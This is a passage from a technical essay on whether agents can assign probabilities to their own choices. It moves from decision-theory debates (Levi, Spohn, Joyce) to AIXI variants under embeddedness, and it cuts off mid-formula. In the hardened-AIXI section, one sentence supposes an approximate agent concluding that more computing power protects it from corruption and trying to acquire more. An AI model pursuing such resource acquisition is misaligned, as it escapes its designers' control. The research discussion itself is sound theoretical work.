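Economists study the same problem without asking about obligation. In the 1950s, Robert Strotz described planners whose preferences change over time, so that they abandon plans they sincerely made. A naive planner expects to follow its current plan, while a sophisticated planner predicts what it will want later and chooses the best plan that it will carry out. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin compared naive and sophisticated people who are biased towards the present.

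The professor can have such a bias. Suppose that the effort of writing subtracts 16 points, all in the month when he writes, and that writing brings 26 points later, for the same total of 10 as before. At any time, he counts what he feels now in full and everything later at half its value. When the invitation arrives, all the consequences lie in the future, so he values accepting and writing at $(26 - 16)/2 = 5$ points, accepting and not writing at −2.5, and declining at 1.5. He would therefore like to accept and write.

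A month later, the effort is immediate. Writing is now worth $26/2 - 16 = -3$ points to him and not writing is still worth −2.5, so he doesn't write. If he is naive, he accepts and ends up with −5. If he is sophisticated, he foresees the change of mind, declines, and gets 3.

He can do even better if he can commit himself in advance. Suppose he promises to give a colleague 2 points later if the review never appears. Not writing is then worth $-(5 + 2)/2 = -3.5$ points when the time comes, so he writes, and he gets the full 10 points without giving any up. A naive professor would see no reason to make the promise.

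But accurate self-prediction does not always lead to a better outcome. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, someone can see one film on one of four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 points in that order, and she values any later film at half its points. If she is naive, she plans to see the last film and waits through the first two Saturdays, because half of 13 is 6.5. On the third Saturday she prefers 8 points now to 6.5, so she sees the third film. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would compare 5 points now with half of 8 and go then. She foresees this too, so on the first Saturday she compares 3 points now with half of 5 and sees the worst film.

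A planner does at least as well as the policy it imagines for its later moves, provided it values the same rewards in the same way on every turn. The filmgoer's later selves have different preferences, so that result doesn't apply to her. She is in effect playing a game against them, and predicting their moves correctly can leave her worse off.

### Assigning probabilities to the present choice

The professor's calculation used a probability for writing but none for accepting. Some philosophers think he could not have had a probability for accepting while deciding whether to accept. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of zero or one, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities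 at all.

Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis in 1977. His simplest argument is that a decision-maker has no use for the probabilities of her own acts. She needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like the result, and she chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. This is the same point as the cancellation of $q$ in a one-step forecast. A defender of such probabilities, quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", but sees no need to ban the probabilities as long as they are not used to calculate expected utility.

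Spohn's other argument is about betting. On a common view, someone's probability for an event is the share of the prize that she would pay for a bet on it. Suppose she is choosing between red and white wine, and white is worth 4 points more to her. She would accept a bet that costs 10 points and pays 15 if she drinks red, because she could then drink red and gain 5 points, which is more than the 4 she loses by giving up white. She would refuse a bet that costs 4 and pays 6, although the odds are the same, because it would gain her only 2 points. Her willingness to bet therefore depends on the size of the gain and doesn't reveal a probability.

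*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) gives a different form of the betting argument. Suppose that an agent prefers $a$ to $b$ and can also bet on her own choice. If she bets on $a$ and chooses it, she is sure to win, so she should pay any price up to the whole prize for the bet. If betting rates are probabilities, her probability for $a$ is therefore one. By the weak thesis, $b$ is then no longer an option, so her only options are those that the principles of rational choice would recommend. The principles would then never rule anything out, and Levi avoids this result by rejecting the agent's probabilities for her own choices.

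Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together does not make someone willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, an agent who has some doubt that she will choose $a$ should not pay as much for a bet on $a$ as the bet would win. Levi answers that there is no room for this doubt, because the agent controls both the choice and the bet. On his account, if she considers the bet separately, she is predicting her choice and not deliberating about it.

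According to Rabinowicz, the betting arguments show only that betting rates sometimes fail to measure probability, because the offer of a bet can change the probability of the event. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could reveal the agent's probability for $a$ without changing it. The agent agrees to a bet on $a$ with prize $S$ and price $C$, but the other party decides whether she buys or sells it, and she has no idea which. Her expected gain is $P(a)S - C$ if she buys and $C - P(a)S$ if she sells. If she judges the deal by the lower of these, she accepts only when both are zero, which means that $P(a) = C/S$. The deal gives her no new reason to choose $a$ or to avoid it. Rabinowicz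 admits that such complete ignorance is rare, so the arrangement shows that the probability could be connected to betting but doesn't provide a practical way to measure it.

Hájek attacks the strong thesis more directly. Someone may have a probability this morning for ordering red wine tonight. Under the strong thesis, she loses that probability when she starts to deliberate and regains it when she has decided, though she has learned nothing that would justify either change. The thesis also rules out probabilities for some events that depend on the choice. If Hájek's wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq for his holiday, he can't have a probability for her worrying while he is choosing between Iraq and Italy. Finally, an agent who is certain to choose rationally may still have to work out which choice is rational. Until she does, the inferior options remain possible as far as she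 knows, which blocks the last step of Levi's argument.

Levi's position is less extreme than his slogan, because he grants that a deliberating agent could have such probabilities without contradicting herself. He thinks they would be useless, which makes Spohn's first argument the important one. That argument holds for most ordinary decisions.

### When the choice is evidence about its result

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, finds a use for these probabilities in a case that Andy Egan invented as an objection to causal decision theory. An assassin is aiming at a king. Killing him is worth 10 points, shooting and missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Among people in the assassin's position, 30 per cent have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they always miss. The lesion also makes them bolder, and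 70 per cent of those who have it shoot. Only 10 per cent of the others shoot, and they always hit.

At first the assassin thinks it 30 per cent likely that he has the lesion, so shooting is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$ points. But 28 per cent of the population shoots, and three-quarters of those who shoot have the lesion. If he becomes sure that he will shoot, the value of shooting falls to −5, which gives him a reason not to. If he instead becomes sure that he won't, his probability for the lesion drops to 12.5 per cent and the value of shooting rises to 7.5, which gives him a reason to shoot after all.

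Egan took causal decision theory to recommend shooting, based on the 4 points. Joyce replies that this figure holds only while the assassin thinks he is unlikely to shoot. His preference for shooting is evidence that he will shoot, and he should take it into account before he acts. As he becomes more confident that he will shoot, he also becomes more confident that he has the lesion, and shooting looks worse. His estimates settle when he thinks the lesion is 50 per cent likely and both options are worth 0, and he may then do either.

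The probability of shooting at that point depends on what the assassin holds fixed. If he keeps the link from shooting to the lesion at three-quarters, the probability is 60 per cent. If he keeps the lesion's effect on shooting at 70 per cent, the probability is 40 per cent. Joyce leans towards the second method but says he has no principled argument against the first.

In this case the result of the agent's act depends partly on how probable the act was, so Spohn's claim that such probabilities have no role is too strong. Levi could refuse to count the case as a decision. He says that Newcomb's problem, a similar puzzle in which a demon has predicted the agent's choice, is not a proper decision problem if deliberation crowds out prediction. This reply has a serious drawback for an agent that may meet others who have studied its habits, since those encounters would not count as decisions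 either.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the dispute is about words. Frank Ramsey defined degrees of belief through choices among gambles, which rules out a degree of belief about the choice being made. A wider definition could easily allow one, for example by combining the agent's own probabilities with those of a phone assistant that forecasts what its owner will do. Joyce counts as beliefs some states that Ramsey would have called intentions. But Joyce holds that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, and Liu and Price think this is the valuable part of Levi's view.

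### Why later choices still need probabilities

Whether or not the professor can assign a probability to his present choice, he needs one for his later choice. His threshold of 8/15 applies to the probability that he writes given that he accepts, and the calculation doesn't use the probability that he accepts. Levi allows this, since he lets an agent predict her own choices at other times just as she predicts other people's. Spohn at first seemed to extend his ban to future actions, but by 1999 he too allowed probabilities for them.

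Rabinowicz uses a small game to show the problem with forbidding agents to predict their own later choices. Ann can stop at once, which gives her and Bob 9 points each, or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop, which gives them both nothing, or pass the move back to her. Ann then chooses between 10 points each and nothing for either. Continuing is best only if she expects to choose the 10 points at the end and expects Bob to count on that. Even if Bob is certain to pass the move back, she should continue only if she is more than 90 per cent sure of her own last move. A theory that forbade her to estimate this probability could not determine what she should do first.

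Levi does have to be careful about which probabilities he allows. The professor can write the review only if he accepts, so the probability of a review is the probability that he accepts times the probability that he then writes. If he thought a review 10 per cent likely overall and 20 per cent likely given acceptance, he would be committed to a 50 per cent chance of accepting. To avoid giving his present choice a probability, the professor has to do without the overall probability of a review, but he needs only the conditional probability to decide.

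The two disputes are therefore independent. A possibilist can hold that the professor ought to accept and still let him assign a probability to accepting, while an actualist can hold that he ought to decline and still agree with Levi about the present choice. Levi's treatment of plans is closer to actualism, since he denies that an agent's later options are available to her now.

The forecast that helped the professor make the first decision won't help him next month, when he decides whether to write. It would be absurd for him to conclude that he shouldn't write because he is only 20 per cent likely to. Ramsey noticed the same shift of viewpoint. He thought that a person could predict her own future voluntary action, but only by dissociating herself from her future self.

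Some agents can't separate the two viewpoints. Rabinowicz mentions the absent-minded driver, a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. In the usual version, a driver has to take the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 points. Taking the first exit is worth nothing, and missing both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. If he drives on with probability $c$ at each exit, he can expect

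$$4c(1-c) + c^2 = 4c - 3c^2$$

points, which is highest when $c$ is 2/3. To work out what driving on is worth, he needs the probability that he would drive on at the next exit. But he knows that he would be in exactly the same state of mind there, so any estimate of that later choice is also an estimate of the one he is making now.

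## AIXI and joint AIXI: actions as input and actions as data

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has a world model that takes actions as input. Its planner assumes that AIXI will pick the best action on every turn, so AIXI, unlike the absent-minded driver, never has to estimate its own next choice.

### How AIXI learns and plans

AIXI extends Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting a sequence of symbols. The predictor considers every program that could be producing the sequence. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler explanations count for more, and the predictor discards programs that the data contradict. If the data come from a computable probability distribution, the predictions converge to the true probabilities, but no computer can carry out the method in full.

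In AIXI, each hypothesis $\nu_i$ is an environment that receives actions and returns percepts. The expression $\nu_i(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ stands for the probability that it returns the percepts $e_1 \dots e_t$ if it receives the actions $a_1 \dots a_t$. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write AIXI's world model as a weighted mixture:

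$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

The starting weights $w_i$ are positive and sum to at most one. After a history, the weight of a hypothesis is $w_i\,\nu_i(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})/\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, so a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the percepts better than the other hypotheses do.

To choose an action on turn $t$ of a life that lasts $m$ turns, AIXI alternates between maximising and averaging:

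$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})\,(r_t + \dots + r_m)$$

Each sum averages over what the world might do, and each maximum picks the best action given everything the agent will have seen by then. Nate Soares of MIRI describes a simpler rule in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), where AIXI rates whole lists of actions and takes the first action on the best list. The two rules differ when the agent can learn something between actions. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and a sign in the corridor shows which. An agent following the best fixed list finds the prize half the time, while one using the alternating rule always finds it because it chooses the door after reading the sign.

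### No probabilities for its own actions

For any one list of actions, the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to at most one. The sum can be less than one because a program may stop producing output, and the shortfall counts as the probability that the percepts end. With two actions and $t$ turns, there are $2^t$ lists of actions, so the total over all lists can be up to $2^t$. The mixture therefore isn't a probability distribution over histories, and it doesn't assign a probability to AIXI pressing one button or the other.

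Such a distribution can be made by adding the missing action probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a hypothesis can give each action a uniform probability, or any other, without changing its predictions about percepts. ThermodynamicBot did the same, but here it does no harm, because AIXI maximises over its actions and doesn't use their probabilities. An AIXI that knows the way values the ten-step path at its full 100 points. Monte Carlo AIXI can't search every branch, so it needs action probabilities for its rollouts.

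Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, applies Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction to AIXI. This holds for AIXI's later choices as well as its present one, because each later maximum in the formula assumes that AIXI will choose the action on that turn and that the world will receive it. In Professor Procrastinate's place, AIXI would therefore accept the invitation, as a possibilist recommends.

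This confidence is justified for an agent that is truly outside the world. Nothing that happens in the world can alter the agent, so it will run the same calculation with the same goal next turn.

### The radioactive room

A robot cleans up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its computer and makes it take actions it did not choose. Wyeth, who credits the example to Samuel Alexander, thinks plain AIXI would never learn to avoid these rooms. It would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly.

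Suppose that an agent earns 10 points for sealing a leaking drum in the room and loses 30 for knocking it over. Half the time, radiation turns the first action into the second, so a visit is worth −10 points on average. Sweeping the corridor outside is always worth 2. AIXI knows what each action does and assumes that it will seal the drum, so it values a visit at 10 points and goes in. This time, radiation changes its action, and it knocks the drum over and loses 30 points.

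The history now contains the action "knock over", followed by a loss of 30. AIXI reweights its hypotheses by how well they predicted the loss given that action, and they already predicted a loss of 30 for knocking over a drum. None of them predicted that the robot would seal the drum, so none of them was wrong. AIXI therefore still values the next visit at 10 points. Its forecast is the same after a hundred visits, although by then it has lost about 1,000 points instead of earning 200 in the corridor.

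The robot has plenty of evidence that its actions in this room go wrong half the time, but it can't learn this because its hypotheses don't assign probabilities to its actions. Alexei would be in the same position if a clumsy friend grabbed the controller now and then. He would learn nothing new about the game, and he would expect to do well as soon as he had the controller back.

In the anvil problem, a more drastic version, an agent that doesn't regard its computer as part of itself might drop an anvil on it to see what happens. AIXI can represent the end of its percepts, and usually assigns zero reward from then on. But it has no hypothesis in which that computer chooses its actions, and it can't learn this by dropping the anvil, because that would destroy the computer.

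Hutter answers that people believed for centuries in an immaterial soul and mostly took care of their bodies anyway. This answer is weak as it stands, because people also feel pain, and those who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. Engineers could penalize AIXI for damage to its hardware. It would then learn to avoid kinds of damage it had already sustained in mild form, but not why crushing its computer matters more than crushing a chair.

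### The Heating Up game

Soares uses a game to argue that Hutter's framework can't express some situations an embedded agent may face. A box contains ten prizes and is meant to give each agent only one. Action $P$ takes a single prize. Action $X$ cracks the box open and takes all ten, but requires the agent to reverse a hash, which is an extremely long computation. The box also has a thermometer and destroys its prizes if the agent gets too hot, so the agent receives 1 point for $P$ or 10 for $X$ if it stays cool, and nothing if it overheats.

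In Hutter's framework, an environment responds only to the actions it receives, so two agents that send the same actions have the same chances of reward, even if one did far more computing to choose its actions. No such environment can contain the thermometer. Soares concludes that scoring an agent on this game would require locating the agent within the environment and then saying what it could have done there. He thinks nobody yet knows how to do either in general.

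Wyeth doesn't think the example is good. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, then running a computation is one of its actions, and it can learn that some computations are followed by heat and a ruined box. If it doesn't control them, the game is unfair, because an agent whose search always overheats the box will get nothing whether it picks $P$ or $X$. After some experience, the agent will correctly predict this. A LessWrong reader, benjyhirsch, made a similar suggestion in a comment on *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015), the post in which Soares, as So8res, announced the paper. benjyhirsch imagined sensors that report the computer's heat to the agent as part of its observations.

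This reply answers the claim that AIXI could never learn about heat, though it doesn't give Soares the general measure of performance he asked for. The reply also assumes that the agent has an action that reduces its computation. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, has no such action, so a heat sensor would let it observe that it was losing but not prevent the loss.

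Wyeth suggests a better version, in which overheating makes the hardware carry out unintended decisions. AIXI really would fail to learn this, for the same reason it fails in the radioactive room.

### Remembering what it meant to do

The robot in the room went wrong because its history recorded the action it carried out rather than the action it chose. If the robot had recorded its choices, the history would have contained entries such as "seal, lost 30", which would count against any hypothesis on which sealing always works.

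AIXI's definition allows this change because it specifies only the best policy for AIXI's mixture, which determines AIXI's behaviour only after histories it could have produced itself. A misfire makes the history off-policy, meaning that it contains an action AIXI would not have taken. The usual extension accepts the recorded action and plans the best continuation from there. Wyeth and Hutter devised an alternative that recomputes the chosen actions. Wyeth calls it "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation.

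AIXI can recompute its past choices because its percepts determine them, provided that it breaks ties by a fixed rule. Starting from an empty history, it works out its first choice, $a_1$. It adds the first percept it remembers and works out $a_2$, and so on up to the present. It then plans as if it had taken these actions. The history includes the actions it actually carried out only if they show up in its percepts, as when a robot sees its own arm.

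Let $b_t$ be the action carried out on turn $t$, and let $f$ give its probability when the agent chose $a_t$. The world $\mu$ responds to $b$, but the agent can treat the corruption as part of the world:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{b_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, b_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(b_i \mid b_{<i}, e_{<i}, a_i)$$

If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is an ordinary environment that takes actions and returns percepts, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses. The hardened agent does exactly as well with corrupted actions in $\mu$ as plain AIXI does with intact actions in $\mu_f$. In the radioactive room, it learns that choosing to seal a drum brings a loss of 30 half the time, so it values a visit at −10 points and sweeps the corridor instead. If a fault swapped two of its actions, it would learn to choose one in order to perform the other.

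This also gives a better answer to the anvil problem. Before the agent controls anything dangerous, engineers could interfere with its hardware in small, reversible ways. The agent would find that its choices stop having their usual effects when somebody disturbs a particular machine. Under the simplest hypotheses that fit these observations, physical damage to the machine would corrupt the agent's actions, and dropping an anvil on it would cause lasting corruption. The agent could conclude this without representing the machine as the source of its choices.

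Hardening works only if the recomputation is reliable. Radiation that flips bits in the robot's memory could also corrupt its reconstruction of what it meant to do. An approximate agent that gains computing power may work out that it should have acted differently in the past, and attribute the difference to corruption. It might then conclude that more computing power protects it from corruption, and try to get more.

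### Actions as data

A more direct repair is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, instead of treating actions as a special kind of input. Wyeth and Hutter analyse the resulting agent under the name "joint AIXI". Wyeth recalls once thinking that this approach solved the problem, but he now considers it a worse theory of intelligence.

Joint AIXI has a joint model, because each hypothesis $\nu_i$ now assigns probabilities to actions as well as percepts. Write $h$ for the history so far. When the agent considers an action $a$, it predicts the next percept by conditioning:

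$$\xi_U(e \mid h a) = \sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e \mid h a), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

(The second formula in the paper omits the starting weight $w_i$, which the derivation requires.) The weights now depend on the action under consideration. A hypothesis that predicted the action gains weight, so its predictions about the environment count for more.

Suppose a robot has to decide whether to cross an old bridge, and it gives equal weight to two hypotheses. On one, the bridge is sound and robots like this one cross it 90 per cent of the time. On the other, the bridge is rotten and they cross it 10 per cent of the time. Crossing is worth 10 points if the bridge is sound and −20 if it is rotten, and staying is worth 0. AIXI gives the bridge an even chance of being sound, values crossing at −5 points, and stays. Joint AIXI treats crossing as evidence that raises the probability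 that the bridge is sound to 90 per cent, so it values crossing at $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$ points and crosses.

This could be sensible if the designer inspected the bridge and set the robot's inclinations accordingly. But if the robot crosses only because the calculation came out at 7, it would have crossed a rotten bridge too, so its crossing is not evidence about the bridge's condition. In that case, the robot has an auto-suggestive delusion. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI as following a kind of evidential decision theory.

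The shift depends entirely on hypotheses that link the agent's behaviour to the state of the world. If every hypothesis consisted of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ with independent starting weights, the mixture would factor:

$$\sum_{\pi,\nu} w_\pi w_\nu\,\pi(a_{1:t} \,\|\, e_{<t})\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \Big(\sum_\pi w_\pi\,\pi(a_{1:t} \,\|\, e_{<t})\Big)\Big(\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})\Big)$$

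The first factor would cancel from any prediction about percepts, and the second is AIXI's own mixture.

Joint AIXI still plans as AIXI does, by maximising over its later actions, which limits how much it gains from its self-model. In the radioactive room, its hypotheses can represent that half its attempts to seal a drum end with a drum on the floor. But the planner assumes it will seal the drum, conditions on that action, and calculates 10 points as before. To use this information, it would have to average over its later actions as well as over percepts.

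### A sequence that any child could predict

It is also unclear whether joint AIXI can learn at all. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment in its mixture, and Wyeth and Hutter expect the same of joint AIXI. If so, the learning problem is not realizable, meaning that the process generating the data is not among the learner's hypotheses. Soares gives a simple example of a predictor that considers only programs that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Checking them all takes more than $t$ steps, so any world that contains the predictor also runs for more than $t$ steps per turn, and the predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

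Joint AIXI might still work without predicting its own actions, because its planner only needs to predict percepts, and those may follow a simple rule even if the actions don't. In the simplest case, each percept copies the action before it, so pressing 0 gives a reward of 0 and pressing 1 gives a reward of 1. A history might read 00 11 11 00 11, where the first digit of each pair is the action, which could be either 0 or 1, and the second is the percept, which always repeats it.

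Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists as unsolved the question of whether Solomonoff induction learns to predict the repeated digits, and remarks that every child would soon see the pattern. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that it can fail to learn this. For some sequences of this kind, the probability it gives to the correct second digit never converges to one.

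Wyeth and Hutter apply this to joint AIXI. There is some number $c < 1$ such that, on infinitely many turns, the predictor gives the correct percept a probability of at most $c$. The probability it gives to the whole series of percepts is multiplied by at most $c$ on each of these turns, so it tends to zero. If $c$ is 0.9, fifty such turns bring that probability below 1 per cent.

AIXI has no such problem in this world. Its mixture includes the copying environment with some starting weight $w$, and that environment predicts every percept with certainty, so the mixture never gives the whole series of percepts a probability below $w$. If $w$ is one in a thousand, AIXI can give the correct percept a probability below one half at most nine times, whatever actions it takes.

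### What normalisation repairs

The failure has an odd form. Some programs halt or get stuck in a loop, so Solomonoff's mixture always reserves some probability for the sequence coming to an end. The probabilities of 0 and 1 therefore add up to less than one. Solomonoff also defined a normalised version, which divides each by their sum:

$$\hat{\xi}_U(b \mid x) = \frac{\xi_U(b \mid x)}{\xi_U(0 \mid x) + \xi_U(1 \mid x)}$$

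Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor learns the repeated digits, whatever the other digits are. This surprised them because every other result they knew of in the field holds with or without normalisation.

Together, the two theorems imply that the ordinary predictor assigns very little probability to the wrong digit in the long run. If the normalised probability of the correct digit tends to one, the wrong digit's probability must become negligible relative to the correct digit's. Almost all the remaining probability must then go to the end of the sequence. For example, the predictor might assign 0.6 to the correct digit, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to the end. Normalising raises the 0.6 to 0.998. An agent with the ordinary predictor learns how the buttons work, but still assigns significant probability to its percepts being about to stop.

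The proof compares programs that print a string, and may print more after it, with programs that print the string and mark its end. If a program's output breaks the copying rule, the output can be cut off just after the first mistake. A computer can find that point, so the mistake marks the end of the string. Hence the programs that continue the history with the wrong digit have, up to a constant factor, no more total weight than the programs that print the same string with a marked end. Changing the last digit of a string with a marked end alters this second weight by at most a constant factor, so the weight of the programs that print the history with the correct digit and mark the end gives the same kind of bound. Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky showed that, along any infinite sequence, the programs that mark the end have a vanishing share of the weight of all programs that print the same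 string. The wrong digit's share therefore vanishes too.

The argument works for any rule that a program can check on every string. Wyeth and Hutter use it to show that, after normalisation, joint AIXI's predictor learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, as long as the percepts keep coming. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. The theorem also doesn't establish how long learning takes, whereas AIXI's starting weight limits its total error from the first turn.

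### Who chooses the actions

Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave, because neither uses the fact that joint AIXI chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about its choices, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

By the negative theorem, some sequence of button presses defeats the predictor. That sequence must be uncomputable, because Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that the predictor succeeds on every computable one. Joint AIXI might still produce such a sequence, since its choices may be uncomputable too. But an agent that has understood the copying world will press 1 on every turn, and an endless series of ones is easy to predict. To defeat its own predictor, joint AIXI would have to keep pressing both buttons in an uncomputable order, forgoing one point for each 0. That seems unlikely, but nobody has proved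 that it won't happen.

The positive theorem holds for every sequence of actions, including whichever one joint AIXI produces, but it only covers forecasts about the actions taken. To choose well, an agent also needs good forecasts about the actions it rejects. An agent that wrongly believes a lever is dangerous may never pull it, and so never learn that it is safe. AIXI can also make this mistake. MIRI notes that the known guarantees about AIXI's rewards, as opposed to its predictions, all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

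Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that avoids the negative result. They condition each joint hypothesis on the actions separately, which turns it into an environment, and then mix these environments. The weights change only with the percepts, as AIXI's do, but an action can still be evidence within a single hypothesis. The mixture always assigns percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture does, so it learns the copying world whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter call the mixture "fascinating" but say no more about it. They conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to treat actions as input.

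### An agent made of bits

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already gone much further. They first move the agent's program and memory into the environment. On each turn the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually have, which may be different. Then they remove the separate computer that runs the agent. The environment is now a machine with several tapes, and the agent is only the string of bits on one of them. The machine reads and overwrites that tape like any other.

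Let $s_t$ be the bits on that tape at time $t$, $u$ the utility, $\gamma_t$ a discount on later turns, and $\rho$ the probabilities of how the world develops. The value of a history is then

$$V(s_{<t}) = \sum_{s_t} \rho(s_t \mid s_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(s_{1:t}) + V(s_{1:t})\big]$$

and the best agent is the starting string $s_1$, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. The formula has no actions or percepts. AIXI's formula maximises on every turn, but this one maximises only once, before anything has happened.

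Their example is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart. The best starting square may have to detect and avoid them, and after a few steps the agent may no longer have a clear edge.

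Everything that caused problems for AIXI is now part of $\rho$. A program that does badly in radioactive rooms has a lower value than one that stays out of them, and nobody has to model the corruption separately. Self-reference causes no difficulty either, because the definition picks the program with the highest value, whether or not that program reasons about itself.

Wyeth and Hutter grant that Orseau and Ring's definition seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but complain that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Soares objects that someone has to provide $\rho$, which must already contain our beliefs about the world, so the definition doesn't explain how an embedded agent could arrive at such beliefs. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about $\rho$. MIRI objects that the definition takes the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer who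 looks at the world from outside and chooses an agent to put into it. That designer is a Cartesian agent with a single action. Orseau and Ring accept that in their framework only whoever writes the first program makes a genuine choice, and add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

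## Self-AIXI and reflective oracles: models that include the agent

AIXI does not predict its own actions. Joint AIXI does, but its planner overrides those predictions by assuming the best action on every later turn. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues defined in 2023, instead values an action by predicting what it will do afterwards.

The agent keeps two mixtures. One, $\xi$, covers environments, as AIXI's does. The other, $\zeta$, covers policies and is the agent's self-model:

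$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

The weight $\omega(\pi \mid h)$ is the agent's probability that it is following policy $\pi$, given its record so far. The agent updates these weights on its own actions, as AIXI updates the weights of environments on percepts. With $r$ for the reward in percept $e$ and $\gamma$ for the discount on each later turn, the agent values an action by

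$$Q(h,a) = \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,\big[r + \gamma V(hae)\big], \qquad V(h) = \sum_{a} \zeta(a \mid h)\,Q(h,a)$$

and takes the action with the highest $Q$. AIXI would have a maximum over actions in the second equation, where Self-AIXI has an average weighted by its self-model. Self-AIXI therefore maximises only once, over the action it is about to take.

The self-model $\zeta$ then updates on each action the agent takes. If the agent finds a better action than the one $\zeta$ predicted, it takes that action, $\zeta$ learns to predict it, and the agent assigns more value to the steps leading up to it. AlphaZero improves in much the same way, but uses a neural network instead of Self-AIXI's Bayesian mixture.

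Catt and colleagues compared two versions of Monte Carlo AIXI on five small problems. One simulated its later moves at random, and the other used a learned predictor of its own actions. Each agent played each problem once, for 10,000 turns, with 500 simulations per move. The scores are average rewards per turn over the last 2,000 turns.

| Problem | Random later moves | Learned self-model |
|---|---|---|
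| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The self-model clearly helped in three problems and made no significant difference in the other two. Catt and colleagues note that the original agent can also play these problems optimally, given more data and computing time. Both agents still searched a tree of moves, so the experiment tests the benefit of guessing later moves better, not the one-step rule in the definition. Both also took occasional random actions, about 200 in all, which the definition doesn't include.

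### The convergence claim

The main theorem states that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. Write $\pi_S$ for Self-AIXI's policy, $V^*_\xi$ for the value of acting as AIXI does, and $V^{\pi_S}_\xi$ for the value of acting as Self-AIXI does, both measured with the mixture $\xi$. Then for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\mu\big[V^*_\xi(h) - V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h)\big] \to 0$$

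as the history $h$ grows. The average is over histories that Self-AIXI itself produces.

If $\pi_S$ is one of the policies in the self-model $\zeta$, then $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent's actions. Self-AIXI always takes the action with the highest $Q$, so once $\zeta$ predicts its actions well, it can gain almost nothing over $\zeta$ by changing a single action. An agent that can't improve by changing any single action, in any situation, is already acting optimally.

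The words "in any situation" cause the trouble, because $\zeta$ learns only about situations that the agent gets into. Catt and colleagues cover the rest with a condition that they call "sensible off-policy". Let $\Delta(h)$ be the gap between the best possible value and the value that the agent expects from its predicted self. In the form the proof uses, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big] \le (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big], \qquad 1 + \alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

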